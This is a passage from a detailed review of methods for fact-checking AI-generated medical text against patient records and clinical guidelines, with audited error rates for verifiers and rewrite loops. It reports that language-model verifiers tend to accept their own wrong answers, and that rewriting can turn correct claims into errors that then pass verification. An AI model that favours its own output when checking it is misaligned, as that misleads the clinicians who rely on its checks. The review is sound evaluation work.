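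A sentence that clinicians paste into note after note can also take up much of the list given to the judge. VeriFact removes exact duplicates, but copies with small edits remain, and the judge may count them as independent confirmation. It may do the same with AI-written errors already in the record, such as the planted diagnoses in the experiment described earlier.

Missing records cause VeriFact to flag true statements. If a patient is new to a hospital and nobody has imported the old notes, VeriFact will flag much of the medical history, even if the patient and the doctor both know it is correct. A hospital could reduce the problem by importing outside records before running VeriFact, but it can't do much about facts that nobody wrote down.

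### Rules instead of a judge

Fixed rules can catch a creatinine of 1.2 in the summary that should be 2.1, and they cost less to run than a language model. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker that uses such rules for its verdicts. It turns each statement into four fields: a clinical entity, an attribute, a value and a time. "Metoprolol 50 mg daily on discharge" would become the drug, its dosage, the amount and the date. The checker then finds the most similar statement in the record and applies six checks.

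| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Numbers | The summary has creatinine at 1.2 mg/dL and the record has 2.1. |
| Negation | The summary has "no evidence of pneumonia" and the record has treatment for pneumonia. |
| Time | The summary has a fever ending before discharge and the record has it continuing until discharge. |
| Incompatible states | The summary has a patient on a breathing tube and breathing room air unaided at the same time. |
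| Implication | The summary mentions pneumonia but no antibiotics, which the record shows the patient received. |
| Presence | The summary leaves out an important treatment. |

A claim that fails any check counts as unsupported. The checker gives the same answer every time, and the clinician can see from the name of the failed check what to look for. But the last two checks test for omissions, so they can mark a correct claim as unsupported. For example, a record of pneumonia supports the claim "The patient had pneumonia" whether or not the summary mentions antibiotics.

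The researchers tested the checker on 3,786 claims from 104 summaries by a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. They report 89.0% precision and 82.3% recall, but they treat a supported claim as the positive case. Their figures imply the following counts:

| | Unsupported claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags | 656 | 502 (false alarms) | 1,158 |
| Checker accepts | 288 (misses) | 2,340 | 2,628 |
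| Total | 944 | 2,842 | 3,786 |

The checker flags 69.5% of unsupported claims (sensitivity) and accepts 82.3% of supported ones (specificity). Of the claims it flags, 56.6% are actually unsupported (precision). Among the claims it accepts, 11.0% are unsupported. Clinicians reviewed the extracted claims before the test, so a fully automatic version might do worse.

Even these numbers may be unreliable. The 944 unsupported claims amount to about nine per summary, yet the two clinicians who reviewed the summaries gave 65 of the 104 the top score for accuracy, defined as "fully supported". In the experiment that removed one check at a time, recall for supported claims reportedly fell from 82.3% to 65.6% without the number check. But in the system as described, removing a check can only let more claims through, so this recall should have stayed the same or risen. Either the description leaves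 something out or the figures are wrong, so we can't tell from this experiment which checks are worth having.

Zeba and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 79.1%, compared with the 78.6% they list for DOSSIER, an earlier system that used Claude 2. The comparison seems to combine results from different sets of claims, so the half-point difference means little. DOSSIER never sends the patient's record to a language model, according to *Dossier: Fact Checking in Electronic Health Records While Preserving Patient Privacy*. The model receives the claim, the medical terms in it and the layout of the hospital's database, and writes a database query. The database then returns the matching rows, which a physician can read without knowing the query language.

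## Checking medical answers against guidelines and rewriting them

A patient's record can't settle a question such as "At what point does this patient need valve surgery?" For answers of this kind, the verifier needs clinical guidelines, the documents in which medical societies set out recommended care. Many guideline checkers also go further than flagging and rewrite the claims they reject. The full loop has six steps:

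1. The generator answers the question.
2. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims.
3. For each claim, a search finds the most similar passages in a collection of guidelines.
4. The verifier compares the claim with those passages and gives a verdict.
5. A language model rewrites the rejected claims.
6. The pipeline checks the new text, and repeats the process until the verifier has no objections or the loop reaches a fixed number of rounds.

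The search matters because it can supply information the generator lacked. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of correction methods, reports that in tests on reasoning tasks, models that tried again without outside feedback sometimes kept their errors or added new ones.

### Cancer and neurology questions

Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, tested such a loop with a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. They posted a first version in May 2025, so most of the results are at least that old.

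The generator received seven guideline passages before it answered. For each claim in the answer, the verifier received seven newly retrieved passages and labeled the claim true or false. Its input also included the question, so that it would not reject a fact about the patient just because no guideline mentioned it. GPT-4o rewrote false claims for up to three rounds and then worked the corrections into the full answer.

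| | Prostate cancer (used for tuning) | Prostate and breast cancer | Tumor board cases | Neurology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 | 60 | 40 | 65 |
| Sensitivity | 78% | 47% | 46% | 52% |
| Specificity | 96% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Precision | 66% | 100% | 85% | 86% |
| Answers improved | 20% | 10% | 50% | 7.7% |
| Answers made worse | 8% | 0% | 7.5% | 3% |

The 78% comes from the tuning questions, which the researchers used to choose their prompts. On the other three sets, the verifier caught about half of the errors. The 80% hallucination detection rate in the abstract is for a different model, MedGemma 27B, on the tuning questions. On the tumor board cases, GPT-4o caught about a quarter each of the hallucinations and inaccuracies. The other errors it caught there must have been claims that lacked information or context, which the study counted separately.

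Some of these percentages rest on very few cases. In the 60-question set, the loop changed only seven answers, improving six and leaving one about as good as before. It changed 32 of the 40 answers about tumor board cases, which came from meetings where specialists discuss the treatment of real cancer patients. Of those 32 changes, 20 improved the answer and three made it worse. This is the study's most encouraging result, but a single medically trained coauthor rated these answers, under supervision, while four physicians independently rated the 60-question set.

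The loop looked less effective on AMEGA, an automated benchmark that scores answers to 135 questions against 1,337 criteria drawn up in advance. It raised GPT-4o's score from 25.4 to 26.5, while a simpler method called self-refine, in which the model criticizes and revises its own answer, raised it to 28.3. The two methods did about equally well for three newer Gemini models. For the very small Llama 3.2 3B, the loop was clearly better, adding 4.4 points while self-refine added 0.8. AMEGA gives credit for covering expected points, so a revision can score higher by adding material without removing any errors. But when GPT-4.1 rated the correctness of GPT-4o's answers to the tuning questions, the average was 66 out of 100 both before and after the loop. The loop used about ten times as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) as writing the first answer.

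Tuning also meant trading off misses against false alarms. Adding four worked examples to each prompt raised sensitivity from 44% to 78% but lowered precision from 95% to 61%. (The final pipeline, with its repeated rounds, reached 66%.) The researchers preferred the higher sensitivity because they expected the rewriting step to dismiss false alarms.

### An audit of every flag

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) examine, among other questions, whether rewriting dismisses false alarms. They checked by hand every flag their verifier raised in its first pass over the answers.

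The study uses 160 questions about four guidelines that the European Society of Cardiology published between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 100 describe patients from published case reports, and 60 ask for facts such as treatment thresholds. GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory in six or seven sentences and was instructed not to hedge. A commercial product would normally give the model the guidelines first, so these answers probably contained more errors than a clinician would see in practice.

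GPT-4.1-mini, a much smaller and older model, split the answers into claims, compared each claim with five guideline passages, and labeled it "supported", "refuted" or "unverifiable". The pipeline flagged and rewrote only refuted claims, so a claim that the passages did not address stayed in the answer unflagged, whereas VeriFact would have flagged it. Statements about the individual patient automatically counted as unverifiable.

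The researchers compared four ways of searching the guidelines and ran the whole experiment three times, which gave 1,920 final answers (160 questions × 4 search methods × 3 runs). In each run, GPT-5.4 wrote one answer per question and all four searches started from that answer, so differences at the first check came from the search or from chance variation in the verifier.

| Search setting | Flags | Real errors among them | Precision |
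|---|---|---|---|
| Large passages, such as whole tables | 141 | 63 | 44.7% |
| Small passages, such as single recommendations | 154 | 72 | 46.8% |
| Small passages from the right guideline | 157 | 71 | 45.2% |
| Small passages from the right section of the right guideline | 154 | 78 | 50.6% |

Of the 606 flags, 284 marked claims that contradicted the guidelines. The verifier wrongly flagged 235 claims that agreed with the guidelines. Another 50 claims were correct according to some other source and did not directly contradict the guideline collection, and 37 followed a different version of the guideline. A clinician might well want a warning about outdated advice, and counting those 37 as real errors raises precision over all the flags from 47% to 53%.

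Restricting the search to the right guideline section gave the best results, but with about 150 flags per setting, a six-point difference in precision could easily be chance. The filter also relied on a label showing which section each question came from. In practice, the software would have to ask the clinician for the section or guess it, and a wrong guess would keep the right passage from reaching the verifier.

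The same claim could be flagged in several settings and runs, so the 606 flags covered only 160 distinct claims (the number of questions was also 160, by coincidence). Of these claims, 59 (37%) were real errors. Among claims flagged in all four settings, 56% were real errors, compared with 26% of those flagged in only one.

Most of the 59 real errors were small. Twenty-five involved a wrong number, such as a shifted threshold or dose, and 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation, for example by turning "should be considered" into "is recommended". Only six cited a guideline for something it does not contain. Small errors are hard to judge from five short passages because the verifier has to work out whether a passage applies to the same patients as the claim and whether a difference in wording matters.

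The audit may have slightly underestimated the verifier's precision. A physician coauthor reviewed the 62 distinct claims that the audit had provisionally labeled as real errors and moved three of them to another category. The paper describes no similar review of the claims labeled as verifier mistakes. Any real errors among those would have stayed mislabeled, lowering the measured precision.

### How many errors the verifier accepted

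To estimate how many errors had gone through unflagged, the same physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing any model's verdict. GPT-5.4 had already rechecked 300 accepted claims and disputed 11 of them. The physician reviewed all 11 and a random 89 of the other 289, and found three errors among the 11 and two among the 89. Weighting the two groups by their size gives

(289 ÷ 300) × (2 ÷ 89) + (11 ÷ 300) × (3 ÷ 11) ≈ 3.2%

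with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. The pipeline accepted 14,274 claims at the first check, so about 452 of them were wrong, with a range of 95 to 963. These were near-misses too. Two answers, for instance, gave a threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170.

Masimov and colleagues call the 3.2% a "miss rate", but it is the error rate among accepted claims. They don't calculate what share of all errors the verifier missed. The table below shows that share, calculated for this report from their figures.

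| | Real errors | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier flags | 284 | 322 (false alarms) | 606 |
| Verifier accepts | about 452 (misses) | about 13,822 | 14,274 |
| Total | about 736 | about 14,144 | 14,880 |

The verifier's sensitivity is 284 ÷ (284 + 452), or about 39%. It would be 75% if there were only 95 misses and 23% if there were 963. Specificity is about 98%, but because only about 5% of the claims were wrong, false alarms on about 2% of the 14,144 correct claims outnumber the 284 errors the verifier caught.

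The estimate is fragile because it depends heavily on the 89 randomly chosen claims. If the physician had found one error among them instead of two, estimated sensitivity would be 49%, and with three errors it would be 32%. No second physician reviewed the claims, so a single debatable verdict could shift the result that much. The sample was also limited to claims the verifier had marked "supported". Errors may be more common among the "unverifiable" claims, for which the search found nothing useful.

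### How rewriting turns a false alarm into an error

The metformin example from earlier shows how a loop can damage a correct answer. Suppose an answer correctly gives the 1,000 mg limit for a patient with reduced kidney function, but the search returns only the passage with the usual limit of 2,000 mg. The verifier rejects the claim, stating that the limit is 2,000 mg. The rewriting model, instructed to fix only this problem, changes the dose to 2,000 mg. At the next check, the search returns the same passage, the claim now matches it, and the loop ends because the dangerous answer has passed verification.

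The cardiology pipeline worked similarly. GPT-5.4 received each rejected claim with the verifier's one-sentence reason and had to fix that problem. The table shows what happened to the 59 distinct claims that were real errors and the 75 that the verifier had rejected by mistake.

| Outcome | Real errors (59) | Verifier mistakes (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at the end | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened into a safer statement | 8 | 17 |
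| Made wrong by the rewriting | 4 | 15 |
| Kept unchanged | 1 | 12 |
| Still rejected after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes in different settings or runs | 2 | 5 |

So the rewriting step did not reliably dismiss false alarms, and one in five became an error. Vladika and colleagues had also measured how often this happened. With GPT-4o, no false alarms became errors in three of their test sets, but 17% did in the tumor board cases. With other models, on the tuning questions, the rate was sometimes much higher, reaching 44% for MedGemma 27B and 50% for Llama 3 70B, though each figure is based on only a few false alarms.

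After the last round of the cardiology experiment, the verifier still rejected 76 claims in the final answers. Of these, 49 were errors, and rewriting had introduced 17 of the 49 (35%). The other 27 had never been wrong.

Despite this harm, the pipeline reduced the number of hallucinated claims a little less than sixfold, from 284 flagged at the start to 49 in the final answers. Those 49 errors were in 32 of the 1,920 final answers, or 1.7%. Masimov and colleagues conclude that the pipeline cut hallucinated content by roughly an order of magnitude, but they compare the 284 claims flagged at the start with the 32 final answers that contained errors, not with the 49 errors themselves.

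A bigger problem is that the 1.7% covers only errors the verifier was still flagging. It excludes the estimated 452 errors the verifier had accepted, about one for every four answers. If all of those stayed in the text, rewriting cut the total from about 736 errors to about 501, or by roughly a third. Given the confidence interval for the accepted errors, the reduction could be anywhere from 19% to 62%. That is still an improvement, but the study does not show that 98.3% of the final answers were free of errors.

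The study's other measure of success, convergence, has the same weakness. Between 85.2% and 95.1% of the correction loops ended with no rejected claims, depending on the search setting. A loop can end this way because the model fixed the error, because it made the claim too vague to reject, or because the verifier accepted a claim that was still wrong.

### When another rewrite is worth the risk

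Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, offer a simple formula for weighing repair against damage. They developed it for general tasks such as mathematics and coding, but the reasoning also applies to medical claims. Let b be the probability that a text is already correct, α the probability that a rewrite fixes a wrong text, and β the probability that a rewrite spoils a correct one. The expected gain from one more rewrite is

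gain = (1 − b)α − bβ

which is positive only if b is below α ÷ (α + β). In other words, even a good rewriting model does more harm than good once nearly everything it receives is already correct.

For the cardiology study, we can estimate α as 38 ÷ 59, or 64%, and β as 15 ÷ 75, or 20%. With these values, rewriting reduces errors overall if more than about 24% of the flagged claims are real errors. The actual share was 37% of distinct claims, so rewriting was worthwhile, provided that a new error is no worse than an old one. But if the generator had made errors in fewer than about 2% of its claims instead of 5%, this share would have dropped below 24% with the same verifier, so the same loop could make a better generator's answers worse.

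In *VERGE*, Hooman, Nigam and colleagues (2026) report results that fit this pattern, though their system labels clinical notes instead of answering questions. Llama 3.1 8B labeled each note for six symptoms and a family history of colorectal cancer. A verifier then checked the labels against the note, and a second step revised the doubtful ones for up to five rounds. Precision rose from 76.4% to 84.9% with almost no change in recall (here the share of documented findings that the system labeled as present). The loop corrected 98 labels and made 35 correct ones wrong, but the balance depended on how good the initial labels were.

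| Findings | Precision before the loop | Labels corrected | Labels spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, rectal bleeding, rectal pain | 47% to 80% | 84 | 18 |
| Diarrhea, constipation, weight loss | 89% to 94% | 7 | 15 |
| Family history of colorectal cancer | 42% | 7 | 2 |

VERGE also has a safeguard that a guideline checker could borrow. A revision that changes a label to "present" must quote the note, or the system sets the label back to "absent". The 1.5% of labels that never settled went to a person.

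Extra rounds can worsen the balance between wrong answers corrected and correct ones spoiled, because the texts still in the loop are the ones the verifier keeps rejecting, rightly or wrongly. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that, on general reasoning problems, models became steadily worse at recognizing correct answers that remained in the loop, although the process as a whole corrected 10.8% of wrong answers and spoiled only 3.9% of correct ones. On a deliberately difficult mathematics test, Wu and colleagues stopped rewriting once the expected gain was no longer positive. The share of correct answers was 60.6 percentage points higher than with a fixed five rounds, and the average was 0.72 rewrites. Extra rounds aren't always harmful, though. Vladika and colleagues saw the rate of false alarms fall from 2% to zero over three rounds.

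How much rewriting helps also depends on the model that does it. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026) had four models rewrite their explanations of medical answers after showing them which statements had been flagged. GPT-5.4-mini cut the share of claims that contradicted medical references from 4.2% to 2.0%, while Llama 3.2 3B made no measurable improvement. Yet the same Llama model gained the most from fact-checking on the AMEGA benchmark, probably because AMEGA gives credit for useful additions, whereas Jang and colleagues counted false statements. Their figures may somewhat overstate the improvement, because the model that flagged the statements also judged the rewrites.

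A rewriting model can also remove unsupported claims by replacing most of the answer. The survey of correction methods describes an experiment in which two editing systems, RARR and EFEC, revised the same drafts using the same evidence. EFEC raised the score for how well sources backed the text by 12.9 points but fully preserved the intended meaning in only 16% of drafts. RARR raised the score by 8.0 points and preserved the meaning in 90%. If we looked only at the score, we would choose EFEC, even though it usually changed the draft's meaning.

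### Repeated runs and a second verifier

Running the cardiology pipeline again produced noticeably different flags. A single run caught between 35.6% and 41.2% of the 59 known errors, depending on the search setting, and three runs together caught between 71% and 80%. In each setting, more than half of the errors caught were found in only one of the three runs. Because one run cost less than two cents per answer, Masimov and colleagues recommend running the pipeline three times wherever missed errors matter.

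The gain may be smaller than it looks. The 59 known errors include only those that at least one check flagged, so errors that every check missed don't lower these percentages. The single-run figures resemble the 39% calculated above, but they measure something different. GPT-5.4 also seems to have written a new answer for each run, so an error "missed" in one run may never have appeared in that run's answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a hospital would gain by checking the same answer three times.

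Vladika and colleagues tried combining several verdicts on the same claim, using the same model and prompt. F1 rose slightly, but sensitivity fell, so they left this step out. A majority vote would have that effect, because it discards any error flagged by only one of the verdicts. Rejecting a claim after a single "false" verdict would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

A different model might be more useful than another vote from the same one. In the cardiology study, GPT-5.4 rechecked all 606 flagged claims and 300 accepted ones, using the same prompt and passages as GPT-4.1-mini. The two models agreed on 74.2% of the claims, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.505, which is usually considered moderate. Because two-thirds of the sample were flagged claims, the percentage understates how often the models would agree in normal use. With the proportions of flagged and accepted claims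 found in the full set of answers, they would agree about 95% of the time, though kappa would hardly change.

GPT-5.4 also rejected 234 of the 284 real errors, but it rejected 113 of the 235 claims that the audit had found correct. It accepted the other 122, so a stronger verifier reading the same five passages would have avoided only about half of these false alarms. The same passages may have misled both models on the remaining 113, or the audit may have mislabeled some of those claims as correct.

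The pipeline could combine the models by flagging a claim only if both reject it, or by flagging it if either does. The paper doesn't compare these rules directly, but its counts allow rough estimates.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini alone | 39% | 47% |
| Both models must reject the claim | 32% | 61% |
| Either model may reject the claim | 58% | 38% |

The last row is especially uncertain because it depends on three errors that the physician found among 11 disputed claims. Requiring both models to agree looks safer for automatic rewriting because it cuts false alarms by more than half. GPT-5.4 would not have rejected the claim in 20 of the 44 cases where the study found that correction had done harm. The "either" rule is more useful if a person reviews the flags, because 27% of the accepted claims that GPT-5.4 disputed were wrong, compared with 2% of the other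 accepted claims.

However, GPT-5.4 had also written the answers it checked, so it was not a fully independent second opinion. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six fairly small models on questions about medical images, and each was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models. After adjustment for each model's general leniency, the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for its own wrong answers. When models revised their answers over five rounds using their own verdicts, at least two-thirds of the initially wrong answers in each dataset ended up both wrong and accepted. GPT-5.4 is a much stronger model and had guideline passages to read, so the effect may be smaller in the cardiology study. Masimov and colleagues can't rule it out, because their generator and both verifiers came from OpenAI.

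## Small models trained to judge whether a source supports a claim

Most of the verifiers in the last two sections were *LLM judges*, general language models prompted to return a verdict. The alternative is a much smaller model trained for this one task. It usually takes a claim and a source and returns a label such as "supported". Some models also return a reason or a probability. A probability lets the user set a threshold for accepting claims. A small verifier doesn't normally split the text or search for evidence, so in a pipeline like VeriFact's it would replace only the judge.

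The usual argument for a small model is cost. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) puts the cost of 1,000 checks at $8.93 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and about five cents with Jev, a specialized commercial verifier. The narratives in the VeriFact test contained about 46 atomic claims each, so checking one narrative would cost about 41 cents with GPT-6 Astra and a fifth of a cent with Jev. A hospital that discharges 50,000 patients a year and checks one narrative for each would pay about $20,000 with GPT-6 Astra or $110 with Jev. Longer sources and repeated checks would raise both figures, but $20,000 is not a large sum for a hospital of that size. The difference matters more to someone who wants to check far more claims than that.

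Privacy is a better reason for a hospital to use a small model. If the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) are public, the hospital can run it on its own computers, so patient records never leave the building. Jev doesn't offer this benefit because it runs as an online service. The hospital also decides when to change a model it runs itself, whereas a provider can alter or retire a hosted one. Large open models, such as the Llama 3.1 70B that VeriFact uses, can run on site too, but they need far more expensive hardware.

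### From entailment models to MiniCheck and its successors

The oldest models of this kind test for *entailment*, a task also called natural language inference. They take two texts and classify the first as implying the second, contradicting it or doing neither, the same three verdicts as in the naproxen example.

Entailment models can still be useful. The second, smaller model that helped Afzal and colleagues match their annotators' scores was an entailment model, a version of DeBERTa. On its own, it gave summaries of research articles an average score of 85.4 out of 100, much closer to the annotators' average than the GPT-4o mini judge's was. For answers written from supplied passages, DeBERTa's average was 83.0, the annotators' was 87.3 and the judge's was 100. The judge was clearly too lenient. DeBERTa's averages were closer to the annotators', but two raters can reach the same average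 while objecting to different facts.

Because scientific claims needed their own test data, Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) built SciFact, described in *Fact or Fiction*. It contains 1,409 claims about biomedical research, with labels for whether a paper's abstract supports the claim, refutes it or lacks the information to decide. Annotators wrote the claims from sentences in which one paper cites another, without seeing the cited abstract. A cited paper normally supports the sentence that cites it, so an expert wrote negated versions to get refuted claims, avoiding giveaway words such as "not". Annotators also marked the sentences that justified each "supports" or "refutes" label. When a second person labeled 232 of the claim-abstract pairs, agreement was good (Cohen's kappa of 0.75).

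SciFact uses abstracts because people can label them faster than full papers and because earlier attempts to label full documents produced poor agreement between annotators. Annotators found evidence in 63% of the cited abstracts, so more than a third are labeled "not enough information", even if the full paper contains evidence. Each label covers only one claim and one abstract. Deciding whether the claim is true would take a systematic review of the research.

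HealthVer followed in 2021. Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Med-V1*, describe it as a collection of real-world medical claims checked against biomedical abstracts.

About 1,400 expert labels are enough to test a verifier but few to train one. MiniCheck (2024) got around this by training a small model on synthetic examples of supported and unsupported claims. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that this model matched GPT-4, then a leading model. MiniCheck's developers also set up a public ranking of how well verifiers judge whether a given context logically supports a statement, described in LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. The ranking covers 11 datasets, none of them specifically medical, and uses *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Random guessing scores 50%.

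Other models have since overtaken MiniCheck. Its 7-billion-parameter successor, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, and IBM's Granite Guardian followed the same approach. (A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the values it learns in training.) By November 2026, *decision models*, which answer closed questions with a probability rather than text, held the top five places. The leader, nimble-v4-max, has 27 billion parameters and scores 79.5%. A version a third of that size scores 77.8%, so a hospital with modest hardware would lose less than two points, at least on general text.

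### How Med-V1 learned from other models' votes

Jin and colleagues, most of them at the US National Library of Medicine, applied the synthetic-data approach to medicine. They trained two versions of Med-V1, one from Llama 3.2 and one from Qwen 2.5, each with three billion parameters. The training had five steps:

1. **Write claims.** The researchers drew a million articles at random from PubMed, the library's database of biomedical papers. For each one, GPT-4o mini read the title and abstract and wrote one claim that the article could support and one that it could refute.
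2. **Find other articles.** A search model retrieved the ten most similar articles for each claim, giving about 20 million pairs of a claim and an article.
3. **Vote on labels.** GPT-4o mini scored every pair from −2 (strong contradiction) through 0 (not addressed) to +2 (strong agreement), with a written reason. The researchers kept claims whose articles had received a mixture of scores and had Llama 3.3 70B and o3-mini score those pairs too. A pair entered the training set if two of the three models gave the same score and the third was at most one point away.
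4. **Fine-tune.** The small models trained on the resulting 1.5 million pairs, learning to write both the reason and the score.
5. **Reinforce.** The small models then practiced on the same pairs. For each one, a model wrote five answers, and training made the better ones more likely. The reward was 0.5 × (2 − the distance between the model's score and the label), so an exact match earned 1 and a score one point off earned 0.5. An answer in the wrong format earned −1.

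The second step makes the training examples more realistic. For example, GPT-4o mini wrote one claim from an article suggesting that aprotinin reduces blood loss in liver transplants more than another drug does. The search then found a different study in which patients on the other drug lost the least blood, and the panel labeled the claim and that study a strong contradiction. Pairing each claim only with its source article would have produced few such conflicts.

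To check the labels, three annotators with biomedical training scored 100 of the pairs separately, then discussed their differences to reach a consensus. The synthetic label matched the consensus exactly in 74 cases. The annotators' first scores matched it in 54, 57 and 69 cases, even though the annotators had helped form the consensus. When the researchers counted only the direction (support, contradiction or neither), the synthetic labels matched in 87 cases and the annotators' first scores in 73 to 78.

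So the labels seem at least as good as one trained person's, although 100 pairs is a small sample. The voting rule had already removed the pairs on which the models disagreed most, which were probably the hardest. Voting added little here, since Llama 3.3 70B alone matched the consensus in 73 cases.

The researchers tested Med-V1 on about 14,300 claim-source pairs from five datasets, including SciFact and HealthVer. The largest dataset pairs statements from AI-written health answers with the articles they cite, and two others contain claims adapted from yes-or-no research questions. Accuracy is the share of pairs for which the model's verdict matches the dataset's, using three basic verdicts and averaged so that each dataset counts equally.

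| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The two small models before training | 0.511 and 0.515 |
| Med-V1 (Llama and Qwen versions) | 0.728 and 0.732 |
| Large models, from Llama 3.3 70B to GPT-5 | 0.717 to 0.736 |

Almost all of the improvement came from fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning added 0.8 percentage points to the Llama version and 0.2 to the Qwen version, and it made the Qwen version slightly worse on three of the five datasets. Memorization doesn't explain the result, because leaving out the test articles that had also appeared in training, about 8% of the total, lowered the averages by no more than 0.6 points.

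Med-V1 has three billion parameters and matches much larger models, which is impressive. But a hospital can't tell from accuracy alone how many unsupported claims the model would let through.

### Why Med-V1 and the benchmark disagreed

With an accuracy of 0.73, Med-V1 disagreed with the label on more than a quarter of the pairs. For each version of the model, two annotators examined 100 of these disagreements, 20 from each dataset.

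| What the annotators concluded | Llama version | Qwen version |
|---|---|---|
| The model's verdict was also acceptable | 62 | 65 |
| The claim was too poor to judge | 6 | 6 |
| The model misread or overlooked evidence | 10 | 9 |
| The model read the evidence correctly but drew the wrong conclusion | 22 | 20 |

In 68 and 71 of the 100 cases, the model hadn't clearly made a mistake. Some labels were wrong. One dataset lists the claim "there is software for automated analysis of FISH images" as supported, but the abstract is about creating such images (FISH makes genes visible under a microscope) and doesn't discuss analyzing them. Other cases depended on how to treat partial support. One claim listed four treatments as effective for post-traumatic stress disorder, and the abstract covered only two of them. The label was neutral, while Med-V1 answered "partial agreement", which the benchmark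 counts as support. A strict verifier should flag that claim, so an answer rated "acceptable" can still let an unsupported claim through.

One of Med-V1's real mistakes involved the claim that febrile seizures make epilepsy more likely to develop. The model marked the claim as supported, even though its explanation included the statement that the article did not directly confirm it. Software that acts on the score alone would miss this contradiction, though a clinician who read the explanation might notice it.

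Some of this benchmark's labels are wrong, so a verifier that judged every pair correctly would score below 100%. This may partly explain why models of very different sizes score nearly the same.

The data don't justify multiplying Med-V1's 27% disagreement rate by the roughly 30% of disagreements that were real mistakes to get a true error rate of about 8%. The annotators took 20 cases from every dataset, regardless of how many disagreements it had, and didn't review any cases in which the model and the label were wrong in the same way. They also read the model's explanation before deciding, which may have made them more willing to accept its verdict.

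The review also doesn't prove that Med-V1 is as good as GPT-5, because the annotators didn't review GPT-5's disagreements. If fewer of those were real mistakes, GPT-5 would be the better verifier despite its similar score. About 30% of Med-V1's disagreements were real mistakes, so the plateau in scores doesn't mean verifiers can't improve further.

### MedVAL: a risk level for the whole text

Med-V1 judges one claim at a time and does not rate how serious an error is. *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedVAL, a Stanford method that trains a model to compare a complete AI-written text with the complete input it came from, list the errors and assign one of four risk levels.

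| Level | Risk | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No expert review needed |
| 2 | Low | Expert review optional |
| 3 | Moderate | Expert review required |
| 4 | High | Expert must rewrite the text |

Physicians helped to define the levels, but they labeled none of the training examples. GPT-4o produced those in three steps. First, it wrote a second version of each text with errors of a randomly chosen severity, from 0 (none) to 1 (dangerous). Next, it graded both the clean version and the altered one. A filter then compared the grades with the requested severity:

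agreement = 1 − [c² + (e − δ)² + (e − c − δ)²] ÷ 6

Here δ is the severity requested, c is the grade for the clean version, and e is the grade for the altered one. The researchers kept a pair if agreement was at least 0.9. Suppose they asked for moderate errors (δ = 0.67) and GPT-4o correctly gave the clean version a 0. If it graded the altered version as low risk (0.33), agreement would be 0.96 and the pair would stay. If it found no errors in the altered version, agreement would be 0.85 and the filter would remove the pair.

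Mild errors can pass the filter. If δ is 0.33 and GPT-4o misses the errors completely, agreement is still 0.96, and the altered text becomes a training example of "no risk" because the label is GPT-4o's grade. Even so, all four models in this comparison did better when trained on the 1,131 examples the filter kept than on the full set of 2,000. The smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, had an F1 score of 0.43 for the four risk levels with filtering and 0.33 without.

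For the test, 12 physicians graded 840 AI-written texts from six tasks, including radiology summaries, consultation notes, and Spanish translations of hospital narratives. Many of the texts contained deliberately planted errors, and the physicians rated 44% of the texts level 3 or 4, which the study counts as unsafe. The next table shows how well each model separated safe from unsafe text before and after MedVAL training.

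| Model | Unsafe texts flagged (sensitivity) | Safe texts accepted (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9% → 92% | 96% → 56% |
| Qwen3 4B | 86% → 84% | 64% → 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% → 79% | 65% → 79% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% → 85% | 81% → 83% |
| GPT-4o | 84% → 79% | 86% → 91% |

Only Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini improved on both safe and unsafe text. Qwen3 4B and GPT-4o became better at accepting safe text but slightly worse at catching unsafe text. Llama 3.2 3B went from calling almost everything safe to flagging 44% of the safe texts.

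The study's main result is that average F1 for detecting unsafe text rose from 66% to 83%. Nearly four-fifths of that gain came from Llama 3.2 3B, which started at 15%. The average for the other four models rose from 79% to 83%, a much smaller but still worthwhile gain.

The models are less reliable at assigning the exact risk level than at separating safe texts from unsafe ones. The best small model, the trained Qwen3 4B that Stanford released as MedVAL-4B, reached an F1 of only 0.53 across the four levels. GPT-4o reached 0.59 after training. Aali and colleagues also report that GPT-4o performed no worse than a single physician, within a small margin, on 90 texts. They tested only GPT-4o this way, so the result isn't evidence that a four-billion-parameter model can replace a physician's review.

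In ordinary use, MedVAL-4B would also raise many more false alarms for each unsafe text it caught than in the test. At the test's rate of 44% unsafe texts, about 73% of its flags would be correct. If only 5% of texts were unsafe and its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about 15% of its flags would be correct.

### Choosing between a verdict and a risk level

| | Med-V1 | MedVAL-4B |
|---|---|---|
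| Text checked | One claim | A complete summary, note or answer |
| Source | Title and abstract of a paper | The complete input the text came from |
| Result | Score from −2 to +2, with a reason | List of errors and a risk level from 1 to 4 |
| Can report omissions | No | Yes |

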